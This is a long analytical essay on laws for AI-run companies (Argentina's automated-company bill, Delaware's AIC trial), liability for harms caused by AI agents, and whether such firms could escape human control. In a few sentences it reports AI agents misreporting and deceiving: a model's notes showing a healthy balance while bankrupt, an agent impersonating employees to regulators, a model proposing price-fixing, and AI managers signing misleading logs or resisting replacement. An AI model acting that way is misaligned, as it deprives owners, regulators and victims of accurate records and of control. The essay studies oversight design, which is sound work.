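Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the three scholars who proposed the A-corp summarise it. The automated company is part of a broad reform of company law. President Javier Milei promoted it in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation", in which AI agents or robots would exercise independent judgement without human employees. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the idea within days.

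Despite the name, an automated company under the bill would need a human administrator to oversee its operations, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, says automated companies already exist in some forms, such as a supermarket without cashiers.

Milei's description partly fits the bill, since a company can have an administrator and no employees. But a company whose human administrator must supervise the AI's decisions is not "non-human" in terms of control. The amount of supervision would depend on the administrator. A person who administered a thousand automated companies, as the Sark director did with ordinary ones, could not supervise any of them properly.

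Accounts of the bill differ on ownership and liability. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) says that human shareholders would be optional but that a human would be liable for the company's debts. CNA reports that the company itself would be liable for damage caused by its AI, and does not mention companies without shareholders. Whether a company must have shareholders matters because it is unclear who else could replace a bad administrator.

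Article 14 of the bill would require the company to declare in its charter that it is automated and to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. In CLS Blue Sky Blog, the A-corp's proposers call this "a label, not a leash". They point out that the bill makes the company liable for harm but provides no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners to help victims find the right company. This gap is serious for someone cheated online by an anonymous agent. It matters less to a shopper overcharged by the software in Duprat's supermarket, because she knows where it happened.

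The bill would also recognise DAOs if they identify and register their token holders. A DAO that keeps its token holders anonymous could still operate, but without the legal benefits. In early July, when the bill was still a proposal, the president's office said no companies or investments were connected to it.

The three forms place ownership and control differently:

| | A-corp | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company |
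|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Identified humans | One member, which must be a Delaware entity during the trial | Shareholders, though by one account they are optional |
| Who decides | The AI that holds the main key | An AI manager chosen by the member | AI, under a human administrator |
| Who pays for harm | The company, and sometimes an owner at fault | The company, and the member in some cases | The company, though by one account a human answers for its debts |
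| Who can stop it | The owner or the state | The member, state officials or a court | The administrator, at least day to day |

### Arguments over Delaware's trial

Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, the start-up leading the development of the AIC, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that AI agents can already do business by themselves and that a ban would not stop them. If the United States offers no accountable way to conduct this commerce, they expect it to move offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They would rather test it "in daylight", with capital behind it and officials who can shut it down.

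Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. But an ordinary LLC already protects its owner, whether or not an AI makes its decisions, without having to meet the AIC's capital rules. A supplier might be better off with an AIC than with an LLC that has no assets. The objection would be stronger against a permanent version of the AIC that had weaker capital rules and no committee.

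The people promoting the trial also have something to gain from it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Norm Ai sells AI compliance software and that the Secretary of State, who co-wrote the proposal, would run the sandbox. The Secretary would also chair the committee and appoint two of its members. Rejected applicants could not appeal.

Delaware would earn little from the trial itself. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so a hundred of them would bring in $100,000 a year. The state would earn more if AICs later became a standard form and their founders chose Delaware, whose budget already depends heavily on company fees. The Secretary of State therefore has a reason to judge the trial a success, and an independent evaluator's judgment would be more convincing than the Secretary's.

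Only officials would see most of the information that companies disclose. The records that companies submit would be confidential, and the committee would have to publish just one report, within six months of the last test. Customers and outside researchers would therefore learn little while the companies were trading.

Officials would rely heavily on the AI's own records. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep the company's records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. But a signature shows only which system wrote an entry, so an AI manager could sign a log that looks complete but is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes in YC-Bench still showed a healthy balance when its company was bankrupt, and Mona impersonated two of the café's employees in e-mails to regulators.

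A safer design would use separate software, which the AI could not alter, to record the AI's messages and payments. Inspectors could then compare that record with the bank's. The draft lets officials demand records from the member but does not require such software.

AI-run commerce has already begun, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say, and Skyfall AI and Andon Labs are examples. Those businesses operate openly, through companies that a customer can sue. Businesses that want to be anonymous are the most likely to go offshore, and they would not apply to a sandbox that publishes the member's name, requires cash and allows inspections. Delaware would learn how AI managers behave in companies that volunteer for supervision. To reach the others, a government would need a mandate like the A-corp's, under which banks and computing providers turn away unregistered agents, and Delaware's draft does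 not attempt that.

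## Who answers for harm at the end of a chain of control

A person who is accountable for a harm may have to pay for it, have to explain how it happened, or deserve blame for it. All three usually fall on the same person. A driver who runs a red light and hits another car pays for the damage, tells the police what she did and takes the blame. When a chain of control includes software, the three can fall on different people or on nobody.

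Even in a small case, a company can be made to pay for harm without anyone explaining it and without any individual taking the blame. This happened in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could fly immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him C$650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody explained why the chatbot had made the promise.

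### A false answer about almonds

Suppose Ana still owns Larch Holdings, which owns Larch Coffee, and an AI manager still runs Larch Coffee through three worker agents. Larch Coffee has $100,000 in assets and no insurance. Chloe is now its only director. The company has started selling cold brew in kegs to caterers.

In March the AI manager switches to a cheaper oat milk that contains almonds. The ingredients list on Larch's website updates automatically, but the manager does not update the customer service agent's notes. In April a caterer in California asks that agent whether the cold brew contains nuts, and it says no. Two guests at a conference suffer severe allergic reactions and permanent brain damage. Their losses total $9 million, and the caterer loses contracts worth $1 million. Nothing is wrong with the drink itself, so the whole $10 million loss comes from the false answer.

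### The worker agent and the AI manager

The guests cannot sue either program, because a program is not a legal person and has no money. Programs are not legal persons under English law either. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, started from that premise in its draft statement on AI liability, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Larch can retrain the two programs or switch them off. That might prevent another accident, but it pays nobody.

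### Larch Coffee

The operating company, Larch, is the easiest to hold responsible. The caterer bought the cold brew from Larch and relied on an answer from the agent Larch had put on its website to answer such questions. Even if the AI manager had privately forbidden the agent to discuss allergies, Larch would probably be responsible for the answer. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, thinks an AI-run company would normally have to honour a contract if the other side had no way of knowing that the company's agent had exceeded an internal limit.

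Larch could point out that the correct ingredients were on its website. Air Canada made the same argument about its fare rules in *Moffatt*, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it. But lawyers still rely on it, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) do in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

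The guests bought nothing from Larch, so they need a different claim. If a human employee had carelessly given the false answer, they could have relied on *vicarious liability*, under which an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives the rule, which covers "torts committed by employees". A program owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit a tort, and Larch is not vicariously liable.

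The guests must therefore prove that Larch itself was careless. That is easy here because nobody had arranged for the agent's notes to be updated when the recipe changed. It would be harder if Larch had tested the agent on 10,000 allergy questions and found no errors. Larch would have been liable for a human employee's carelessness, however well it had trained her, so replacing her with software can weaken a victim's claim. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes treating AI systems like employees for this purpose, which would remove the disadvantage to victims.

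California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, does not close this gap. Since 1 January 2026 it has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but Larch can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was partly at fault, such as a caterer who ignored the label on the keg. The autonomy defence was already weak. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with it, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims.

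The guests and the caterer would probably win. Larch Coffee would then have $100,000 to pay $10 million in claims, or one cent for every dollar.

### Larch Holdings and Ana

To collect the rest from Larch Holdings, the victims could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil. Their best argument is that Larch Coffee had far too little money for a business that could seriously injure people, but courts often require more. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi said that the taxi's owner had split his business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance per taxi. New York's highest court held that this alone was not enough to make him pay, and left it to the legislature to raise the minimum.

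Larch Holdings could also be liable for its own carelessness. In *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for pollution from a subsidiary's factory just because it owns the subsidiary, but can be liable if it ran the factory itself. If engineers at Larch Holdings wrote the AI manager's instructions and forgot about allergies, the victims could sue Larch Holdings for its engineers' mistake. Such claims may become more important as groups of companies use AI, since one team can easily set up the AI managers for every company in a group.

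The same distinction applies to Ana, who is not liable if she only collected dividends. But if she told the AI manager to stop paying for a weekly allergen check, the guests could sue her for that decision, and her limited liability as an owner would not protect her. The guests could not rely on the rule in *USACafes*, because she did not use her control of Larch's property to enrich herself.

### The company that made the model

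Suppose a developer sold Larch the customer agent. Larch's contract with the developer may limit what Larch can recover, but the guests had no such contract. In the United States they could claim that the developer was negligent, and AB 316 would apply to the developer too. The guests would still have to show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of harm and could reasonably have prevented it.

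The Taskforce's final statement on English law, which does not bind courts, says that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. But it also says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports. On that view, a company that sells a finished agent to answer customers unsupervised is at greater risk of liability than one that supplies a model for thousands of uses.

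A supplier may also be liable under agency law, because a company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US federal court declined to dismiss a claim that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues also describe a lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, in which California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The allegations concern cyberattacks, but a ruling could influence what courts expect of developers more generally.

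The EU has gone further with a new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so someone hurt by an agent sold before then must rely on older law. EU countries also have to write the directive into their own laws. By late October, Germany had made good progress and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

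Suppose Larch expands to Dublin, buys a new customer agent in 2027 and has the same accident there. Once Ireland has passed its law, the guests could sue the developer, or a business that had sold the agent under its own brand. If the developer were outside the EU, the guests could also sue the importer. They would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove, but a defect was likely, the court would have to presume the agent was defective unless the developer proved otherwise.

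The developer would probably blame Larch's outdated notes. If the agent was defective too, for example because it never checked a current ingredients list, Larch's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the guests. The developer could also argue that a false sentence is information rather than a product. The directive does not cover information such as e-books, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), but it does cover the software that produced the sentence. Courts will have to decide how that distinction applies to an agent that only answers questions.

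The caterer's company would get nothing from the developer under the directive, which lets only natural persons claim and does not cover lost business. It would therefore apply to $9 million of the $10 million. This limit matters a lot for agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear an AI agent's losses.

The EU may still add to the directive. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and the law has not changed yet.

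### The human administrator

Being Larch Coffee's director does not make Chloe liable for everything the company does. The guests would have to show that she herself was careless. They might succeed if she knew about the new oat milk and never asked how the customer agent would get that information.

Saying that nobody could have predicted this particular error would not help her much. Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh and a boy suffered burns when a lamp fell in and caused an unusual explosion. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. Similarly, a food company can foresee that a false answer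 about allergies might injure someone. A strict duty on directors suits Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own system for registering and controlling AI agents, but this part of their argument rests on old cases unrelated to AI.

### Crimes that require intent

A prosecutor would have more trouble than the guests, because fraud requires an intent to deceive and no human in the chain had one. Under US federal law, a company can usually be guilty of a crime if an employee committed it at work and meant at least partly to benefit the company. If a human salesperson had lied about the almonds to win the caterer's order, her intent could count as Larch's. Larch's agent had no intent that a court would recognise, so there is nothing to attribute to the company. For AICs, Delaware's draft bill would let courts presume the intent.

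Some crimes do not require intent. In *United States v Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was guilty of a food-safety offence because rats had got into a warehouse, although he had told his staff to deal with the problem. The Supreme Court held that he could be guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, but accepted that someone powerless to do so would have a defence. If the label on Larch's kegs had also been wrong, Chloe could have been at risk under the same law.

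Italy has an offence aimed more directly at AI. Since 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, it has been a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system if this endangers life or safety. A prosecutor can rely on the missing oversight and need not find a human who wanted the harm. But EU law normally treats chatbots as limited-risk systems, so the offence probably wouldn't cover Larch's customer agent.

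### Finding out what happened

The guests may want an explanation as well as money, and they may need the explanation to get the money. Larch's logs could show that the AI manager ordered the new oat milk, sent the customer agent no message about it, and left the old notes in place, and that the agent read those notes without opening the ingredients list. That would explain the accident well enough to prevent another, even if nobody can say why the model did not check further.

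Larch has reasons both for and against keeping such logs. The Innovation Attorney, who has drafted Delaware operating agreements for three decades, says disputes about authority usually depend on disorganised internal documents, such as an old e-mail chain. An automatic log could settle them much faster. It can also protect an owner by showing that she supervised carefully, but if it shows that she ignored warnings for months, it can help a victim sue her.

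Under the EU directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives defendants a reason to produce their records, but a weak one if the company has no money left. If Larch Coffee goes bankrupt and stops paying for its servers, the logs may disappear before anyone asks for them, so it would help if someone outside the company kept a copy.

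### Why a company with little money takes too little care

Suppose that before the accident, Larch had a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. The expected harm was $100,000 a year. But Larch could lose no more than the $100,000 it had, so its expected liability was $1,000 a year.

For $20,000 a year, Larch could have paid someone to check the agent's answers about allergies. The check would have halved the risk, preventing $50,000 of expected harm a year, but it would have reduced Larch's own expected liability by only $500. The other $49,500 of the benefit would have gone to customers and caterers, who were not paying for the check.

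Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay *judgment-proof*. An AI manager told only to maximise Larch's profits would skip the check, just as it would skip the boiler inspections. If the accident destroyed the business, Larch would also lose its future profits, which gives it another reason to be careful. But even if those profits were worth $500,000 today, the check would save Larch only $3,000 a year.

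AI could worsen this problem by making it cheaper to split a business into many companies. The taxi owner in *Walkovszky* would have had to hire a lot of people to run a thousand companies, but Ana could copy her AI manager a thousand times and give each copy a company with one kiosk and a few thousand dollars.

### Capital, guarantees and insurance

All the remedies are meant to put more money at stake. The table shows how much the $20,000 check would save whoever had to pay, depending on how much money the victims could reach.

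| Money the victims could reach | Expected liability per year | Yearly saving from the check |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| $2.1 million | $21,000 | $10,500 |
| $4 million | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A *capital rule* would require Larch Coffee to hold a minimum amount of money. The check pays for itself only if that amount exceeds $4 million, so a minimum of $50,000 or even $500,000 would not change Larch's decision. If Larch could earn five percentage points more by investing $4 million in its business than by keeping it in cash, a $4 million minimum would cost it $200,000 a year. That is ten times the cost of the check, and few coffee companies could afford it.

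Under a *parent guarantee*, Larch Holdings would promise to pay if Larch Coffee could not, so no money would have to sit idle. If Larch Holdings had $2 million of its own, the victims could reach $2.1 million, and the check would save the group $10,500 a year, still less than it costs. The check would save more than it costs only if Ana guaranteed the debts herself and had several million dollars. A guarantee also loses its value if the guarantor moves her money elsewhere. Suppliers can ask for a guarantee before they deal with Larch, but conference guests cannot, so a legislature would have to require one to protect the guests.

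A fair premium for $10 million of *liability insurance* would be about $100,000 a year plus the insurer's costs. If the insurer cut the premium by $50,000 for companies that checked their allergy answers, Larch would spend $20,000 on the check. But the law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because Larch would not choose to pay more than $100,000 to avoid an expected liability of $1,000.

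Insurance also depends on what the insurer can observe. If an insurer charged every coffee company the same premium, an insured company would have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers have little experience pricing the risks of AI managers. Copies of a model also make the same mistakes, so insurers face the risk that one fault in a popular model will cause accidents at thousands of companies in the same month.

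For strangers like the guests, compulsory insurance still looks like the best of these remedies, because it makes a large sum available to them without requiring the company to hold it. Chesterman also wants the law to require financial security for harm that AI might cause. But the minimum cover has to keep up with the cost of actual injuries, which $10,000 a taxi did not, and victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer, as Italy's new decree allows. The EU directive has a weaker safeguard for bankruptcy, because it only permits member states to compensate victims whom nobody else can pay.

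### The argument for a responsibility gap

Even if insurance paid the guests in full, they could still ask who was to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict everything the machines do. Applied to Larch, the argument has four premises.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over whether it happened.
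2. No human in the chain met both conditions. Ana did not know about the oat milk, Chloe never saw the agent's answer, and the developer knew nothing about Larch's recipes.
3. The AI manager and the customer agent cannot deserve blame, because they are not moral agents.
4. The harm was not simply bad luck. If a human had changed the recipe and forgotten to tell the person who answers customers, we would have blamed her.

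The conclusion is that the guests suffered a harm for which somebody ought to deserve blame, and nobody does.

The first premise is hard to reject, since few people would blame Ana for harm she could not foresee or prevent. The fourth is easier to question, because a business that replaces a careless employee with a machine may turn some wrongs into accidents, and that is not always a loss if the accidents are rarer and the victims are compensated. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third premises.

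### Can a non-human deserve blame?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, challenges the third premise by comparing AI systems to companies. Both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the world. People already hold companies responsible for what they do, so responsibility cannot require being human.

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit use examples of group votes to argue that blaming a company is not just shorthand for blaming the people in it. Suppose three directors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, agree that their company will launch a drink only if its supplier is reliable, its label is clear and the staff know how to serve it. Ana doubts only the supplier, Ben only the label and Chloe only the staff. They vote on each point separately, and each passes by two votes to one, so the company launches the drink. Each director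 would have decided against the launch on their own views, so the decision belongs to the company in a way that it does not belong to any of them.

List and Pettit argue that an agent can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. List thinks an AI system could meet these conditions in principle. Current systems seem to meet them unevenly. In a simulation, Claude Opus 5 proposed price-fixing even after noting that it might be illegal, so it could apparently make the judgement but did not reliably act on it. List concludes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability.

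In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails, because a company is a collection of humans and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them, whereas an AI system is something humans made. He calls legal personhood for AI systems "responsibility without retribution, a personhood without persons". If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.

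This is a strong objection to making Larch's customer agent pay. List may still be right that an AI system could deserve blame, because a penniless human can deserve blame too. But the objection shows why blaming the agent would do little for the guests, who would get no money from it and probably little satisfaction from seeing Larch delete it.

List's comparison also suggests the simpler answer of blaming Larch Coffee. The company changed its recipe and had no way of telling the part of its business that answered customers. People have always blamed companies for organisational failures of this kind, and it does not matter much whether the parts were humans or programs. Chesterman could accept this as long as humans like Chloe and Ana were still able to change how the company worked.

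### The supervisor who takes the blame

Companies may try to fill the gap by adding a human reviewer. Suppose Larch hires Ben to approve everything the customer agent writes. The agent sends 1,200 answers in his eight-hour shift, so he has 24 seconds for each. He cannot see the suppliers' ingredients lists. He approves the answer about the almonds, as almost anyone would have, and after the accident he is on record as having approved it.

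Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Ben would similarly absorb the blame, protecting the people who designed his job. AB 316 would not prevent this, because it stops defendants from blaming their AI but lets them present evidence about other people's fault.

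Hiring Ben would mostly protect Ana and Chloe, who could say they had arranged for human oversight. It would not protect Larch Coffee from the guests' claims. Ben is an employee, so Larch is vicariously liable if he is careless at work, and the guests might even have an easier claim than they did without him. The human administrator in Argentina's bill could end up in Ben's position if the owners gave that person too much to supervise.

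Ben could do the job properly if Larch changed it. Perhaps ten of the 1,200 answers concern allergies. If the software held back only those ten and showed him the current ingredients, he could spend five minutes on each. He would then have the information, the time and the power to stop a false answer, and he would deserve some blame if he approved one anyway.

### Answering for the chain itself

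The most convincing reply to the gap argument is that the second premise is about the wrong moment. Ana had no control over the agent's answer in April, but she had chosen to put an AI manager in charge of a food business. She gave the company $100,000 and no insurance, and she did not ask how it would handle allergies. People similarly blame a drunk driver who can no longer control his car, because he chose to drink before he drove.

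She could also have foreseen the kind of harm. Chatbots had given customers false information well before she set up the chain, as *Moffatt* shows, and anyone who sells food knows that allergies can be dangerous. The developer can give a similar reply only if it warned its customers that the agent might answer from outdated notes. If it advertised the agent as safe to leave alone, it shares the blame.

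This reply has limits. Ana deserves blame for taking a careless risk, but a hundred other owners may have taken the same risk without hurting anyone, and it is hard to say whether she deserves more blame than they do. If she had tested the agent, bought insurance and hired Ben on sensible terms, a very unlikely error might still have injured the guests. Then nobody would deserve much blame. The insurer would pay, the logs would contain the cause of the error, and it would be reasonable to call the rest an accident.

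A chain that nobody really set up is a harder case. Reyes retells a story that the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. In it, Rupert Personless and his partners start a widget company. It grows, sells shares to the public and passes to professional managers as the founders retire. Eventually it buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and leaves every decision to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that the company's legal status would hardly change, so it would still have to honour its contracts.

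The founders of Personless Corporation only wanted to make widgets, so they deserve little blame for what it does later. The managers who handed it to the computers deserve more, but they might have died decades before it hurt anyone. By then, only the officials who decide whether it may go on trading, and on what conditions, could still do anything about it.

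## Whether companies run by AI would escape human control

A company like Personless Corporation loses its humans one step at a time, so it is hard to say when people lose control of it. Today's AI-run businesses are far from that point because the humans above them can still overrule or replace the software. Some researchers think competition could move later companies much further toward escaping human control.

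### A test for loss of control

Humans have lost control of a company if no human can in practice change its aims, stop it or replace its management, even if its documents give them the power to do so. Humans still control Larch Coffee if Ana can close it with a loss she could bear, such as the loss of her investment. If shutting a company down would kill people, humans can't in practice stop it that way.

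*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Suppose Larch sells energy drinks to schoolchildren and Ana would object. To stop the sales, she has to find out about them, decide to act, and get her instruction through to the software that places the orders. If the AI manager's reports never mention the drinks, she will not think of using her votes to stop the sales.

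An owner who chooses not to intervene may still have control. If Ana has not looked at Larch for three years, she can find out whether she still controls it by ordering a kiosk to close on Sundays. If the kiosk closes, she had control all along. Replacing the AI manager for a day would be a harder test, since a program might obey small orders but resist being replaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority. A loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it, so Ana has not permanently lost influence if a lost password locks her out for a weekend.

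Chin and colleagues add that control always means control by a particular party. No owner could intervene in one of Bayern's ownerless companies, but a court that located the company could still dissolve it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when the program running an ownerless company crashes and leaves nobody in charge for a while.

### The argument from competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. They call this *gradual disempowerment*.

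They distinguish two ways people steer such systems. Explicit controls include voting and consumer choice. People have implicit control when a system needs their participation to work. Ana's shares give her explicit control of Larch. The baristas have a little implicit control, because they can refuse to serve milk that smells bad. Amazon's warehouse managers used implicit control when they kept more staff than the software's plan allowed. If machines replace the baristas, Ana keeps her votes, but no worker can refuse a bad order.

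Applied to companies, the argument has five premises.

1. Firms run by AI become cheaper or faster than firms in which humans make the decisions.
2. Firms that keep humans in the loop lose customers and investors.
3. Owners respond by handing over more decisions.
4. AI-run firms come to trade with, own and direct one another.
5. Humans keep their legal rights of control but can no longer use them.

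If all five are true, most of the economy could end up beyond human control even though nobody wanted that and every owner made a sensible choice. There is some evidence that AI speeds up work and that owners are handing over decisions. Networks of AI-run firms that own one another, and owners whose rights no longer have any effect, are still forecasts.

### Whether firms that keep humans will lose

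The evidence that AI-run firms are better is weak so far, since the best models make money in some simulations and go bankrupt in others. But AI can put pressure on a firm's rivals without running the whole firm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Such teams could win on efficiency even if their work reflected human values less well. For example, a rival could beat Larch if its chief executive accepted all of an AI's recommendations more quickly than Dev does.

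Better AI would not necessarily eliminate human firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which the outcome depends on the market and on what AI systems can do. In one case, human-only firms survive alongside firms that mix humans and AI. In another, human specialists keep their jobs while their human coordinators lose theirs, much as Luna's shop has human attendants and an AI manager. People can compete even with more capable AI if their wages are low enough relative to the cost of computing.

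The model also includes two ways people could lose work. In one, their share of the jobs in mixed firms falls gradually. In the other, they work in separate firms until those firms disappear, and the number of employed specialists drops from 12 to zero. Employment figures might therefore give little warning. But the model includes only 14 people, so it cannot predict how many real firms would keep human managers.

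*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the clearest reason why owners might remove humans who do useful work. It describes AI companies delegating research to AI agents, along with the review of that research and decisions such as which research to pursue. A process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose preparing a new menu at Larch takes nine hours and Dev's check takes one. If a program prepares the menu a hundred times faster, preparation takes about five minutes, and Dev's hour is more than 90% of the total. Without the check, Larch would produce menus about twelve times faster.

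Larch would gain little from this, because its customers don't want a new coffee menu every hour. The pressure is much stronger at AI companies, which expect that an early lead could last. It probably varies widely among other industries too, so evidence from AI laboratories does not show that coffee companies must do the same. Customers and insurers may prefer a firm that checks its allergy answers, and a law that requires every competitor to get human approval puts none of them at a disadvantage.

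Firms that saw the danger could agree to hold back, but such an agreement would be fragile. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related problem, in which each firm that replaces workers saves their wages, but all firms share the loss of those workers' spending. Suppose each of ten firms can save $100,000 by automating, but each firm that does so reduces every firm's profits by $30,000, including its own. A firm that automates gains $70,000 whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves $100,000 but loses $300,000.

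The model is about jobs, but an agreement among firms to keep human managers would have the same weakness, because any member could gain by breaking it. Governments could enforce such a rule where firms cannot. According to figures the paper cites, employers laid off more than 100,000 technology workers in 2025 and gave AI as a primary reason in over half the cases. Those reasons are weak evidence of what AI can do, since employers may prefer to blame AI rather than admit they hired too many people.

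### From delegation to dependence

An owner who hands a decision to an AI can still take it back. The argument that companies run by AI would escape human control works only if handing over decisions eventually leads owners to lose that power.

One candidate is loss of skill. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which human inefficiency leads to deeper delegation, which erodes people's abilities and so makes resistance harder. Suppose Dev leaves and an AI manager runs Larch alone for five years. Ana can still dismiss it, but nobody at Larch knows the suppliers any more, so she has to replace it with another AI. If the available models all have similar faults, switching may not help her much.

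Another is that one person cannot watch everything. Chin and colleagues use the term *requisite variety* for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. If Ana copies her AI manager a thousand times and gives each copy a company, a working year of 2,000 hours leaves her two hours per company. In that time she could glance at the accounts but not judge the decisions behind them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people in long chains of delegation may stop examining decisions and keep authority only in name.

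Ana could use other AI systems to monitor the thousand companies. That would help if they were reliable and reported the problems she cared about, but her control would then depend on them.

The premise about AI-run firms owning one another has the least evidence. Agents already trade with one another in simulations, and Seymour Cash supervised Claudius inside a single business. An AI-run company could also legally own another company in several ways. But every real AI-run business described so far has a human-run company above it.

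### Who would be left in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems did what those leaders wanted. They would have every reason to keep their power, and their AI systems could give them excellent advice on how to do it. The essay accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once nobody needed their labour, but argues that this would concentrate power in a few people instead of taking it from everyone.

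A commenter in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, similarly argues that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, yet the companies' behaviour does not diverge massively from shareholders' interests. The commenter therefore expects AI-run companies to return most of their profits to human owners.

This is a serious objection, but shareholders who know little about a company are safe today partly because auditors, directors, journalists and courts watch it for them. In the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, AI systems would do much of the watching. The disagreement is therefore about whether those systems would report honestly and notice what matters. Experiments give some reason for doubt, since teams of AI agents have behaved less ethically than single agents and different models often make the same mistakes, but they do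 not show that AI monitors would fail owners on a large scale.

Even if the objection succeeds, it might not reassure most people. If twelve people controlled the economy, it would still be under human control, but everyone else would have lost control of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out politics. He says accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but ignore feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. He draws on Roland's *War and Technology* for the idea that technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them. He expects conflict over AI to redirect or even reverse its spread, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before it arrives.

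Jedlička is right that people who feel threatened often organise, but they may not win. It is also easier to oppose a specific bill, such as Argentina's in 2026, than many owners who each stop reading their reports.

### Harari's key and Milei's reply

Harari attacked Milei's plan for automated companies in the Financial Times on 8 June, in an article that La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* quotes at length. He called legal personhood an all-purpose key that would give AI agents access to finance, the economy and politics. An AI-run company could own assets, hire people, sue and presumably give money to political campaigns, with no human taking part or bearing responsibility.

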